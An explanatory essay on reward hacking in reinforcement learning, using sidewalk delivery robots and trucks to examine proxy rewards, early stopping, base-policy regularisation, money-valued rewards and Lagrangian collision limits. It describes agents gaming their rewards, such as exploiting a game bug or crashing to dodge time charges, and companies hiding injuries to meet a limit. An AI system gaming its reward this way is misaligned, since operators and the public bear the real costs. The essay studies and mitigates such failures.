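| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
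| Start | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Robot reaches the limit of 10 units | 6.5 | 3.5 | 23 | 13.5 |
| Proxy reaches its maximum | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

At first the robot has effort to spare, so it can increase both speed and care, and both the proxy and true rewards rise. Once it reaches the limit of its effort, it can go faster only by taking less care, so the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Real tasks have many such limits, and training is more likely to lower the true reward as it reaches more of them. The risk is lower when the two rewards point in similar directions.

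This suggests a rule for stopping early. If the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should stop as soon as

proxy gained ÷ distance moved < sin θ × the steepest possible gain

In the example, the angle is 45° and the steepest gain is about 3.16 per unit of distance, so the threshold is about 2.24. The proxy gains 3.16 per unit until the policy reaches the limit, then only 1.41, which is below the threshold, so training stops with a true reward of 13.5. For a real policy, "distance" means the change in how often it takes each action in each state.

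Karwowski and colleagues proved that the rule prevents any fall in true reward if the limit on the angle is correct. It did so in all their experiments, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the task. This loss occurs because the rule stops training when any true reward within the angle could start to fall, even if most would keep rising. The rule also fails if the designer assumes too small an angle. In the example, assuming 20° would set the threshold at 1.08, and training would continue until the true reward had dropped to 10. Expert judgments of a few policies could help estimate the angle for a real robot.

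### Staying near a policy that already works

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines proxies and reward hacking relative to a base policy, which is an existing policy such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

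In the example above, the true reward falls from a peak of 13.5 to 10, which fits Goodhart's law. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking if the starting policy is the base, because 10 is still better than the starting value of 6.

Average speed is a proxy in their sense because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. The correlation no longer holds when a ramp is blocked, which human drivers hardly ever cause. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the two rewards in the same kind of merging task, but they measured it in policies that were learning from the proxy. How well speed measures traffic flow therefore depends on whether people or such policies are driving.

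Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on how much the true reward improves:

true improvement ≥ [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] ÷ r

Both improvements are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. The result holds only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does.

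Suppose r is 0.8. If the proxy improves by 0.5 and χ² is 0.25, the true reward improves by at least (0.5 − 0.3) ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. If the proxy improves by 1 but χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. A larger proxy gain can therefore come with a weaker guarantee on the true reward if the robot had to change its behaviour a lot to achieve it.

The remedy is regularisation, which here means subtracting a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Many systems penalise only differences in the actions chosen in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that small differences in actions can add up. For example, slightly less insulin at each dose can leave a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They therefore also penalise differences in the situations the policy reaches. The table gives the true reward, in thousands, for two of their tasks. Values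 closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Traffic | Insulin dosing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a penalty on differences in actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, with a penalty on differences in situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone made the traffic result about 25 times worse than the base policy's. With the penalty on situations and actions, the policy achieved 84% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. These figures use the penalty weight that gave each method the highest true reward, so a designer who cannot measure the true reward would not know which weight to pick.

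*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) found another weakness in this method. Policies trained with it still reached some situations that the base policy never did, because a second network, which estimates how far the policy has moved, had received too little training. Training that network more reduced the problem. The paper also introduces a method that trains the policy against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. This did better than the earlier method in that worst case, with comparable true reward. But it still needs a value for r, and there is no established way to choose one.

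Staying near the base policy can also prevent real improvements, especially if that policy is poor. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct the reward instead:

1. The software trains a policy on the current reward.
2. A person compares its runs with runs from a reference policy, which doesn't have to be good.
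3. The software learns a correction to add to the original reward. It changes as little as possible where the original reward agreed with the person, and mainly lowers the reward for runs that the person disliked.
4. The process repeats with the corrected reward.

For a delivery robot, a person might compare a fast run that spills the soup with a slower one that doesn't, and the correction would lower the reward for sharp turns. In four simulated tasks, including the blocked on-ramp, the repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy. The method matched or beat the alternatives, though its advantage was not statistically significant in the traffic task. The comparisons came from a formula based on the true reward, with some random errors, so real people might give less useful answers. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance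 worse again.

### When a proxy is good enough

A flawed proxy often does no harm. In Pan and colleagues' table, the true reward did not fall as networks grew for four of the nine proxies. One of the four was for an Atari game about flying a plane. It rewarded staying alive and penalized shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less, but their scores rose because they flew better and survived longer, which earned more points for passing checkpoints. The proxy still led some agents to exploit a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

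Limiting optimisation also helps. In the merging task, the small networks trained on the same flawed reward as the large ones and still merged. A delivery company could therefore get good results from a simple progress reward if its policies are small or stay close to a tested controller. The company would still need to measure spoiled meals, late deliveries and injuries directly, because the proxy reward can keep rising after real results start to get worse.

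Reward hacking is different from a trade-off between two real goals. In Pan and colleagues' insulin task, the proxy is the patient's health risk and the true reward is the cost of treatment, as seen by a patient with little money. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same simulator, but with health as the true reward and cost as part of the flawed proxy. A policy that spends more to keep the patient healthier counts as a failure in the first study and could count as a success in the second. Both health and money matter to patients, and the studies differ in how they weigh them.

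If a delivery robot slows down near a school, it delivers more meals late. Its on-time rate falls, but the operator is no worse off if it considers the added safety worth the refunds. It would be reward hacking if the robot's reward rose while the operator ended up worse off, counting every outcome at the price the operator would accept for it.

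## Writing the reward in money

A designer who worries that arrival rates can rise while profit falls could train on profit itself. Knox and colleagues proposed this for self-driving cars. If every outcome has a price in the same currency, the designer can add them up without inventing weights. Their reward would be the expected change in net profit "across all stakeholders", which covers passengers, pedestrians and the wider public as well as the company. The CostNav paper suggests a narrower reward based on the costs and revenue that the benchmark calculates for a single operator.

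A $3.49 delivery fee counts as income if the reward is the operator's profit, but it cancels out if the reward is summed over everyone, because the customer pays it. That sum instead includes how much the customer values having dinner delivered. A $31.93 refund for spilled soup also only moves money between the operator and the customer, so the joint loss is the wasted soup and the customer's hunger.

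For outcomes that have no invoice, Knox and colleagues suggest using the amount people would pay to avoid them. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone on each delivery would cost $1.16 per delivery, a third of the delivery fee. The operator's version of the reward is easier to build, because most of its prices are already in the company's accounts.

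### Building the reward

The designer lists everything in the operator's accounts that a run can change, then prices each item and decides when the robot receives that amount as reward. The table uses CostNav's prices and the supervisor's wage from the earlier calculation. Injuries and damaged property would need their own rows.

| Event | Reward | When the robot receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
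| Meal arrives intact and on time | +$3.49 | on arrival |
| Meal arrives late | $0 | – |
| Meal spills | −$31.93 | when it spills |
| Assistance event | −$32.88 | when the robot tips over or hits something too hard |
| Supervision | −$0.10 per minute | at every step |
| Wear | −$0.11 per km | at every step |

A penalty is harder to learn from when it comes long after the mistake. If a sharp turn spills the soup at minute 4 and the penalty comes on arrival at minute 20, the critic has to learn which of thousands of actions caused it. Subtracting the $31.93 at the turn avoids this delay. It also removes the incentive in CostNav's refund rule to time out after a spill.

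The $8,000 purchase price stays out of the reward because nothing the robot does can get that money back. Spread over CostNav's 18,250 lifetime runs, the price comes to 44 cents per run. Subtracting 44 cents from every attempted delivery would make staying parked look 44 cents better by comparison, without saving the company anything.

Wear is different because driving can make the company replace the robot sooner. If the robot lasts for 18,250 runs of 4 km, each kilometre uses up about 11 cents of its value. If it will be obsolete in two years however far it drives, the wear charge should be zero. Likewise, the supervision charge applies only if longer trips add paid hours.

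The reward should count each loss only once. The table omits CostNav's $3.49 refund for late runs because those runs already earn no fee. The maintenance bill behind the $32.88 already includes tires, so a designer who adds a per-kilometre charge for tire wear should subtract tire costs from that bill.

Dollar amounts may be too large for a neural network to learn from easily. Dividing every reward by 10 fixes this without changing the ranking of policies, but changing only some of the rewards can change the ranking. For example, if the training software replaces any reward below −10 with −10 to keep learning stable, an assistance event costs less than three delivery fees instead of more than nine.

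Discounting can stop a reward written in money from reflecting profit. RUMOR uses 0.2-second steps and a discount factor of 0.99. A 22-minute delivery would last 6,600 of these steps, so a fee paid at the end would be worth practically nothing at the start. Keeping 90% of the fee's value would take a discount factor of about 0.999984, which makes learning harder because each decision then depends on thousands of later ones. Running the policy less often, say once per second, reduces the problem.

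Potential-based shaping can then guide the robot toward the customer. Suppose the potential is $3.49 times the share of the walkable route that the robot has completed, and zero whenever a run ends. Ignoring discounting, the robot receives the fee in instalments as it progresses. On the last step it gives them all back and receives the real fee if it has earned it. A robot that tips over halfway has received about $1.75. It loses that along with the $32.88, so its total is the same as without shaping.

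### A fast robot and a slow one

Suppose a company has two policies and counts only fees and assistance events:

profit per run = $3.49 × on-time rate − $32.88 × assistance rate

The fast policy delivers on time in 95% of runs and needs assistance in 2%. It earns $3.32 in fees and loses $0.66 to assistance, a profit of $2.66. The slow policy is on time in 80% of runs and needs assistance in 0.5%. It earns $2.79 and loses $0.16, a profit of $2.63.

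The fast policy brings in $0.5235 more in fees per run but has 1.5 more assistance events per 100 runs. The two policies are equally profitable when an event costs $0.5235 ÷ 0.015, or $34.90. Above that cost, the slow policy is more profitable.

CostNav's price is only $2.02 below this limit, and it includes no wages for the person who goes out to recover the robot. At $24 an hour, five minutes of that person's time would be enough to make the two policies equal. Other assumptions matter just as much:

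| Assumption | Fast policy | Slow policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | $2.66 | $2.63 |
| Recovering the robot takes half an hour of wages | $2.42 | $2.57 |
| Repairs cost twice as much | $2.00 | $2.46 |
| Slow runs take five minutes longer, at 10 cents a minute | $2.66 | $2.13 |
| Every run that earns no fee also loses $3.49 | $2.48 | $1.93 |

The last row shows the double count, which increases the fast policy's lead from 3 cents to 55 cents. The fast policy would then stay ahead until an assistance event cost $69.80. A designer who made this mistake would train robots to hurry even if each assistance event cost twice what CostNav assumes.

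### Profit per run and profit per hour

Suppose one policy earns $2.50 on a 30-minute delivery, and another earns $2.00 on a 20-minute delivery. The first earns more per delivery, but the second earns more per hour, $6 compared with $5.

The right figure for the company to use depends on how many orders it has. In a 12-hour day with orders always waiting, the slower policy makes 24 deliveries and earns $60, while the quicker one makes 36 and earns $72. If only 20 orders come in, the slower policy earns $50 and the quicker one $40, because the robot spends the time it saves waiting for the next order. The quicker policy earns more only when there are more than 30 orders a day.

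A reward for single runs can take this into account by charging for the robot's time at the rate it could earn elsewhere. At $6 an hour, the quicker delivery breaks even and the slower one loses 50 cents. At $3 an hour, the two deliveries earn the same. Nobody knows the right rate before training, so the designer can start with a guess, train a policy, measure what the robot earns per hour and use that as the next guess. The charge should fall to zero when no orders are waiting.

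The charge for the robot's time has to continue until the robot is ready for its next order. If it stopped when the robot tipped over, the robot could avoid some of the charge by crashing. A recovery that keeps the robot off the street for two hours on a busy evening costs another $12 in lost deliveries, which would make the slow policy more profitable in the earlier example. The trip back to the restaurants takes time too, and the robot can tip over on the way.

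### When the robot refuses every job

If every run loses money, the best policy under this reward is to decline every order. In CostNav, even CANVAS loses $28.40 per run, while declining an order before the customer pays costs nothing.

The same reasoning applies to a single order. If a run can end only in an on-time delivery or an assistance event, the indifference point is $32.88 ÷ $36.37, or about 90%. A robot should therefore reject a route with an expected success rate of 80% and accept one with 95%. Under RUMOR's reward, which has an indifference point of 6% on a 10 m route, the robot would accept both.

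A parked robot may also have simply failed to learn, because early losses stopped it from practising. From the depot the two cases look the same, but a company can tell them apart:

- Have a person drive the robot by remote control on the same trips, and add up the money with the same reward. If the person makes a profit and the robot could drive as well with its own sensors, the robot has failed to learn. If the person loses money too, refusing may be right.
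- Restart training from a policy that already drives well. If the robot goes on driving at a profit, it was stuck before. If it drifts back to parking, the reward probably favours parking at that level of skill.
- Look at which jobs the robot declines. A robot that turns down a crowded 2 km route and accepts an empty 50 m one is making sensible distinctions. A robot that turns down both probably hasn't learned to drive.

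These checks are easier if declining is a separate action that ends the run at once. Otherwise the robot has to decline by standing still or creeping along the sidewalk, which costs money and gets in people's way.

### Trucks trained on euros

Nobody appears to have published a sidewalk robot policy trained on profit. Knox and colleagues knew of rewards in currency for stock trading and tax collection but not for driving. The closest work since then, *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2024), trained a simulated 40-tonne truck to cover 2,200 m of highway among 15 cars, with a reward almost entirely in euros. The reward added €2.78 for arriving and subtracted €50 an hour for a driver, €0.50 per kilowatt-hour for electricity, and €1,000 for a collision, a near collision or leaving the road.

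A safe trip at a steady 22 m/s would cost about €2.32 and make a profit of €0.46. The truck did not learn to make such a trip, so Pathare and colleagues also tried multiplying the revenue by 36.

| | Revenue at its real value | Revenue multiplied by 36 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrived | 3.6% | 98.8% |
| Ran out of time | 93.4% | 0.4% |
| Collided or left the road | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Average speed | 2.4 m/s | 18.2 m/s |
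| Energy and driver | €6.88 | €3.58 |
| Profit per run, with real revenue and €1,000 per crash | −€36.78 | −€8.83 |

(The last row is calculated from the others and leaves out near collisions and lane changes.)

At real prices, the truck failed to learn, although driving safely would have made a profit. It crept along the highway and still crashed in 3% of runs. Pathare and colleagues attribute the failure to the small profit, which gave the truck little incentive to find the end of the road. With one decision per second, their discount factor of 0.99 turns the ideal trip's profit of €0.46 into a loss of about €0.44. But a truck that stood still until the time limit would lose €1.38 by the same calculation, so even the discounted reward favoured driving.

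Multiplying the revenue by 36 produced a truck that reaches its destination, with lower energy and driver costs than the simulator's own driving model (€3.85). It also made the crash penalty smaller relative to the revenue. At real prices, a truck that otherwise drives perfectly makes money only if it crashes on fewer than about 1 trip in 2,150. With the revenue multiplied by 36, its reward is still positive when it crashes on 1 trip in 12. The trained truck crashed on 1 trip in 125, which at €1,000 per crash costs €8 per trip. A truck that stood still for the full 500 seconds without being hit would lose only €6.94. At real prices, it would be more profitable not to send out a truck with this crash rate.

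Pathare and colleagues had more limited success without the multiplier. They divided the energy and driver costs by the distance covered in each step, which raised arrivals from 2.5% to 73%. This reward is no longer in euros either. At 22 m/s the truck covers 22 m per step, so its running costs become 22 times smaller relative to the revenue and the penalties.

Two years later, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) returned to the problem in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*. They keep three separate rewards in euros, one for revenue minus collision costs, one for driver wages and one for energy. A single policy takes the weights on these rewards as input. On an empty 3 km highway, its cheapest successful trips cost about €3.74, close to the €3.68 that a formula gives for the best constant speed. The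 lowest cost per metre was the same in heavier traffic.

Each set of weights had only five test runs, and the comparison left out any set that led to a collision. A perfect trip makes a profit of €0.73, so one €1,000 collision in about 1,400 trips would cancel the profit. Five safe runs cannot rule out a much higher collision rate. A fixed rule also blocks any lane change when the gap is too small, so the truck's safety doesn't depend on prices alone.

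The same tests show why the calculation has to include revenue. With no traffic, two of the policies moved at under 2 m/s and never arrived. Because runs ended after 200 seconds, these failed trips cost less than €3, which is cheaper than a completed trip. The policies look bad only when the company counts the €4.41 it would have earned if they had arrived.

### How airlines price time

The formula for the truck's best speed balances two costs. Driving faster reduces the driver's wages per kilometre, but air resistance grows with the square of the speed. The total is lowest when

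speed³ = price of time ÷ (2 × price of energy × drag factor)

where the drag factor depends on the truck's size and shape. At €50 an hour and €0.50 per kilowatt-hour, this gives 24 m/s. Doubling both prices changes nothing, because only their ratio matters. Halving the wage lowers the best speed to about 19 m/s. (A truck without a driver would save the wage, though its time would still be worth something to its owner.)

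Airlines have used such a ratio for decades. Airbus describes its purpose as reaching the lowest trip cost by trading hourly operating costs against extra fuel. Roberson (2007), in *Fuel Conservation Strategies*, a Boeing article, defines it as

cost index = cost of time in dollars per hour ÷ cost of fuel in cents per pound

An airline with time costs of $1,200 an hour and fuel at 40 cents a pound would have a cost index of 30. The crew types the number into the flight computer, which calculates the speeds for climb, cruise and descent. On a typical Boeing 757 flight, an index of 0 gives the speed that uses the least fuel, 0.778 times the speed of sound. An index of 70 gives 0.794, and the maximum of 9,999 gives 0.847.

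The cost of time includes only expenses that change with the length of the flight. An engine leased by the hour counts, but one the airline owns may not. Pilots' wages count only if the airline pays by the hour. The same rule excludes a delivery robot's purchase price from its reward.

Roberson also describes an airline whose own prices were far off. It flew its Boeing 737-700s with an index of 45, but a careful study put the best value at 12. The airline had been acting as if time were worth almost four times as much, relative to fuel, as it was. Correcting this would add three minutes to a typical 1,000-mile trip and save $1.8 million to $2.0 million a year. Across its fleets, the airline could save $4 million to $5 million.

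The cost index is a precedent that supports pricing fuel and flight time, which an airline pays for every day, but it doesn't put a price on crashing. The flight computer keeps the aircraft within its speed limits whatever cost index the crew enters.

Shipping companies face the same choice when rising fuel prices lead them to consider sailing more slowly. A ship's fuel use per mile also grows roughly with the square of its speed, so the truck formula applies, with the ship's daily cost as the price of time. A delivery robot saves no energy by slowing down, so its operator has to weigh time against spilled meals and collisions.

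The problem in ride-hailing is closer to the choice between profit per run and profit per hour. A $30 trip that takes half an hour and leaves the driver waiting an hour in a quiet suburb earns $20 an hour. Two back-to-back half-hour trips downtown at $18 each earn $36 an hour. A system that learned to assign drivers by fare alone would choose the suburban trip, so its reward also has to reflect how much the driver can earn next from where the trip ends.

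### The case for keeping proxies

Most navigation researchers still write rewards in points rather than money, as Wang and colleagues did in 2026. A research group has no customers, so it has no fees or refunds to calculate prices from. Companies have fees and refunds, but they also have reasons to hesitate before writing the reward in money.

Prices are uncertain, and small errors can matter. Five minutes of wages can reverse the ranking of the fast and slow robots, and the repair cost used in that ranking could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Prices also differ between customers. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a trip to a drug store matters far more to someone who urgently needs medicine than to someone who wants a snack. They suggest letting passengers say when a trip is important, and a delivery app could let its customers do the same. Using a proxy such as the arrival rate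 avoids these questions only by giving every trip the same value.

Expensive events are also rare, so chance can hide small differences between policies. The fast and slow policies differ by 3 cents per run, while a single assistance event costs $32.88. A company would need about 150,000 runs of each policy to tell them apart with reasonable confidence, which would take 16 years with one robot per policy at 25 runs a day. The company would lose little by choosing the wrong one, and a difference of 50 cents would show up after about 550 runs. But training consists of many small improvements, and in the trucks' case a profit of less than a euro had to stand out against penalties of €1,000.

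A designer can make the feedback more frequent by pricing warning signs. Suppose a company's records show that 1 in 200 close passes ends in an assistance event. Each close pass then has an expected cost of about 16 cents, and the reward can subtract that amount for every close pass instead of $32.88 for each assistance event. This charge is based on the company's records, but it is still a proxy and can fail like any other. The 1 in 200 describes how the old policy drove, and a robot trained on the new reward may make more dangerous close passes. Pathare and colleagues instead priced a near collision at €1,000, the same as a real one. They derive that figure from the share of an insurance claim that the truck's owner pays, although a near collision doesn't lead to a claim.

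Some effects on revenue appear too late to use in training. A customer whose dinner comes cold may stop ordering without complaining, and the company notices months later. Knox and colleagues raise a similar problem with passenger comfort. They suggest that whether passengers use the service again might be a better measure than surveys, which are biased and annoying. But weeks is too long to wait to learn whether the robot took a corner too fast, so the designer needs something measurable during the trip, such as how hard the food shakes.

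A policy trained on one company's prices may also be wrong for another company. A campus service with a $3.49 fee and a city service with an $8 fee should accept different risks. Prices also change within a single company. Jeppesen (2026), which sells flight-planning software, reports that fuel rose from 25.4% to 31.4% of airlines' operating costs in one year. An airline can respond by entering a new cost index, but a robot trained on fixed prices has to be retrained.

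This objection is weaker since the 2026 truck study, in which Pathare and colleagues designed their policy so that an operator with different wages or energy prices can change the weights without retraining. If wages double, the operator doubles the weight on the driver's cost. The method has so far worked only on a simulated highway, and revenue and collisions share a single weight, so an operator cannot raise the penalty for a collision without also raising the reward for an arrival.

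A company can also train policies on proxy objectives and use profit only to choose between them. Chiang and colleagues similarly chose between policies by how often they reached the goal. A delivery company could train 20 policies with different penalties for collisions, sharp turns and delay, run them all on the same routes, and keep the most profitable one. When prices change, it only has to recalculate the profits from the recorded runs. Detecting small differences in profit would still take many runs, and the company couldn't select a policy that slows down for corners if none of the 20 did.

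## Constraints for harms that profit leaves out

Choosing policies by profit removes the mismatch between the reward and the operator's accounts, but profit is still a proxy objective because those accounts leave out most of what happens to other people. For example, a robot might stop on a curb ramp and force a woman in a wheelchair to go back to the previous corner. Her five-minute delay costs the operator nothing, so training on profit doesn't teach the robot to move.

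CostNav's cost model covers pedestrian injuries and property damage, which is more than most rewards cover. Kim and colleagues assign costs that range from $380 for a person who is in a crash but unhurt to $261,200 for a serious injury. They include no cost for blocking someone's path or frightening them.

Profit also leaves out some benefits, such as taking a much heavier vehicle off the street when a robot replaces a car. In ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes* (2026), Vignesh Ram of Serve Robotics says a robot has 1/3,000th of a car's kinetic energy. That is a good reason to expect less severe injuries in a collision, but it has no bearing on whether a wheelchair user can get past the robot.

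### Collisions and blocked sidewalks

On September 12, 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a Serve robot kept swerving into his path. The robot then braked, and his scooter hit it. *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (Disability Scoop, 2025) reports that Serve found the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them had instead put the robot in Chaney's way. The robot came to a full stop, which Serve describes as its fail-safe state, because it sensed a person nearby while Chaney was speeding up to get around it.

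Little of this harm would show up in the operator's accounts. Chaney said his scooter had malfunctioned since the collision, but that he hadn't made his video to sue. The video had more than 26 million views within two weeks, which probably hurt Serve's reputation, but Serve would have avoided this if he hadn't been filming.

In Chicago, Anthony Jonas stumbled over a delivery robot and needed stitches after his eyelid hit the flag that makes the robot easier to see. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reports that he is seeking legal action, so an operator may end up paying for this injury. But the most common complaint from people who responded to the petition was obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. Some of those affected use wheelchairs, walkers or crutches. The city requires companies to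 report injuries, but this doesn't cover blocked paths, and companies can't report injuries they never hear about.

These complaints can't tell us how often deliveries cause harm, because people with a grievance are more likely to respond and nobody has compared the number of reports with the number of deliveries. They do show which harms a company's accounts would leave out.

Some harms come from the fleet as a whole. One morning in August 2026, several Coco robots bunched together on a Chicago sidewalk. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), the company said an error made them reroute simultaneously as they left their station. If the reward is calculated separately for each robot, every one of those routes could score as reasonable.

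### When a fine becomes a fee

A city can make some of these harms reduce profit by fining the operator. Suppose the fine for blocking a curb ramp is $50 and inspectors catch one case in 100, so the expected fine is 50 cents. If waiting on the ramp saves a 10-minute detour and supervision costs 10 cents a minute, the operator saves $1 and loses 50 cents on average. A policy trained on profit would learn to block the ramp.

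Economists would reply that the fine is too low. If each blockage does $20 of harm, a fine of $2,000 at the same rate of detection would in principle make the operator bear the full cost. But the city would have to know the amount of harm and the detection rate, and be willing to charge $2,000 for a single blockage. Knox and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for self-driving cars. Legal penalties include fines, time spent dealing with police and courts, and sometimes prison, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. Adding up the penalties also ignores the harm the offence does to everyone else.

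Local governments have mostly set or considered limits. Chicago's transportation department described its pilot as a test of whether robots can replace vehicle trips (the goal) without inconveniencing other people on the sidewalk (the constraint). The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the city council acts. In one ward, the alderman has let Coco keep its existing area but ruled out further expansion by either company, according to Hoodline's *1st Ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026). Cabrera (2026) reports in *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* that the county is considering speed limits and restrictions on idling and on where robots may operate.

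Vancouver's council had approved a six-month pilot by May 2026, according to Spacing's *Last Mile Urbanism* (2026). In November, Councillor Maloney proposed rescinding the pilot in the motion *Restoring Vancouver's Leadership as an Inclusive, Compassionate and Resilient City* (2026), citing accessibility barriers, the privatization of public space and local jobs.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Philadelphia bill would add a $1,000 surcharge to every sidewalk robot delivery, enough to force the robots out of service. The surcharge is about 287 times the $3.49 fee in CostNav. A robot trained on profit would decline every order, so the surcharge would work as a ban even though it takes the form of a price.

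### The value of statistical life

A designer could price the deaths that Kim and colleagues leave unpriced by using the value of statistical life, for which Knox and colleagues suggest $11.6 million. This figure is a price for small changes in risk, and it does not mean that anyone has agreed to die for that amount. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death.

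A one-in-ten-million risk of death per delivery, priced earlier at $1.16, would use up almost all of the $1.19 that a reliable service has left before paying for the robot. A service that killed one person per 10 million deliveries and roughly broke even would be acceptable under a reward built on these figures.

Many people would object to that result. Estimates of the value of a statistical life come largely from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, but a pedestrian receives neither the pay nor the meal. People also tend to demand more money to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove an existing one, so the same risk to a pedestrian could have two quite different prices.

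Poorer people pay less for safety because they have less money, so a robot that valued safety using local estimates would take more risks in poorer neighborhoods. Using one national figure avoids this, but that figure doesn't reflect what each person would pay.

The figure also doesn't apply to large risks. A robot about to hit someone at a speed likely to kill them shouldn't weigh $11.6 million against the cost of swerving, because what people would pay for a tiny reduction in risk doesn't show what they would pay to avoid near-certain death.

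The main argument for putting a price on death is that otherwise the price is often zero. When governments choose between a safer crossing and a new guardrail, a common price helps them prevent more deaths with the same budget. How a designer applies the price matters as much as its size. If Kim and colleagues scaled the price of a death by the robot's weight, as they do for injuries, it would fall from $11.6 million to about $128,000, less than half their unscaled price for a serious injury.

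### Setting a limit and finding the price

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state an acceptable rate of harm without pricing it. For a delivery robot, the task might be:

maximise average profit per run, subject to collisions per run ≤ 0.01

The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. It turns the limit back into a penalty, but the software adjusts the size of the penalty during training:

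reward = profit − λ × number of collisions

Here λ (lambda) is an extra charge per collision, on top of whatever the collision already costs the operator. Training alternates between improving the policy with the current λ and updating λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (observed rate − limit))

The number η (eta) sets how fast λ changes. Suppose the limit is collisions on 1% of runs, the robot collides on 5%, and η is 100. The update adds 100 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 4 to λ, so the penalty for each collision rises by $4. If the collision rate later drops below the limit, λ falls. The "max" stops it at zero, since a negative λ would reward the robot for hitting people.

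The table describes a made-up robot that becomes more careful as the penalty rises. At each λ, its best policy has a collision rate of 0.2 ÷ (λ + 4).

| Update | λ before the update | Collisions per run | Change in λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0 | 0.050 | +$4.00 |
| 2 | $4.00 | 0.025 | +$1.50 |
| 3 | $5.50 | 0.021 | +$1.11 |
| Eventually | $16.00 | 0.010 | $0 |

A designer who had charged an extra $16 per collision from the start would get the same policy. Charging $4 would give a collision rate of 2.5%, and charging $46 would give 0.4%. With a limit, the designer chooses the collision rate and the price is set during training, instead of choosing a price and accepting the resulting rate.

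At a price of $16 per collision, loosening the limit from 1% to 1.1% would raise profit by only about 1.5 cents per run. A city official who believes that a typical collision does $500 of harm to the person hit can compare that with the $16 and see that the limit is much too loose. A company that objects to the limit can use the same price to show how much profit it loses. A limit can also be easier to set than a penalty, because few people can put a dollar value on a near miss or a blocked ramp, but many could say how often they would tolerate one.

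### What a collision limit can miss

λ depends on the observed collision rate, so chance affects it. Suppose the software checks 100 runs at a time and the robot's true rate is exactly 1%. In about 37% of batches, it records no collisions and cuts λ by $1, which makes the robot take more risks. In about 8%, it records three or more and raises λ by at least $2. Larger batches or a smaller η reduce these swings but slow the adjustment.

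An average collision rate can also hide who gets hurt. If one crowded neighborhood receives a tenth of the deliveries, a robot could collide on 10% of its runs there and on none elsewhere and still meet the 1% limit. Separate limits for each area, or for collisions with wheelchair users, would prevent this. Each limit would need its own λ and enough data to estimate the rate it applies to.

A parked robot meets any collision limit, so a limit on collisions alone rewards stopping whenever someone comes near. Chaney's collision happened because the robot stopped when Chaney came near. The designer needs a second limit, on obstruction, such as a cap on the seconds per run in which the robot leaves too little room for a wheelchair. Miami-Dade's proposed rules on idling also address this problem.

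If the collision limit were zero, λ could never fall. Every collision would raise it, however rare collisions had become, until the robot stopped moving. With any limit above zero, λ is 0 for a robot that stays below the limit, so only the operator's own costs encourage it to reduce collisions further. It therefore makes sense to keep injury and damage costs in the profit calculation and add the limit on top.

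The limit also applies only to what the company counts. Knox and colleagues discuss two safety measures for self-driving cars in California, miles per collision and miles per disengagement (when a safety driver takes over or the car's autonomous mode switches off). Cautious safety drivers take over more often, which prevents collisions but lowers miles per disengagement. A delivery company with a limit on reported injuries could meet it by making injuries harder to report.

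### Violations during and after training

The standard early test of these methods is Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI released in 2019 with *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Simulated robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding fragile objects and dangerous areas. Each step in which the robot does something unsafe adds to a total kept separate from the reward, and the tests allowed an average total of 25 per run of 1,000 steps.

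Ordinary PPO, which ignored the cost, earned high rewards but went far over the cost limit. Versions with a Lagrangian penalty stayed roughly within the limit and earned less. Constrained policy optimization, a more complex method that tries to respect the limit at every update, kept to it less well than the Lagrangian versions did, apparently because its guarantee relies on approximations whose errors were too large.

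Ray and colleagues also measured unsafe behavior over the whole of training, since a robot that ends up safe may have caused a lot of damage on the way. For example, if the made-up robot above is updated after every 1,000 runs, the first ten updates involve about 207 collisions, while the limit would allow 100. After those updates, λ is still only about $10.70 and the collision rate is 1.4%. These collisions hurt nobody in a simulator, but a company could not adjust λ this way on a public street.

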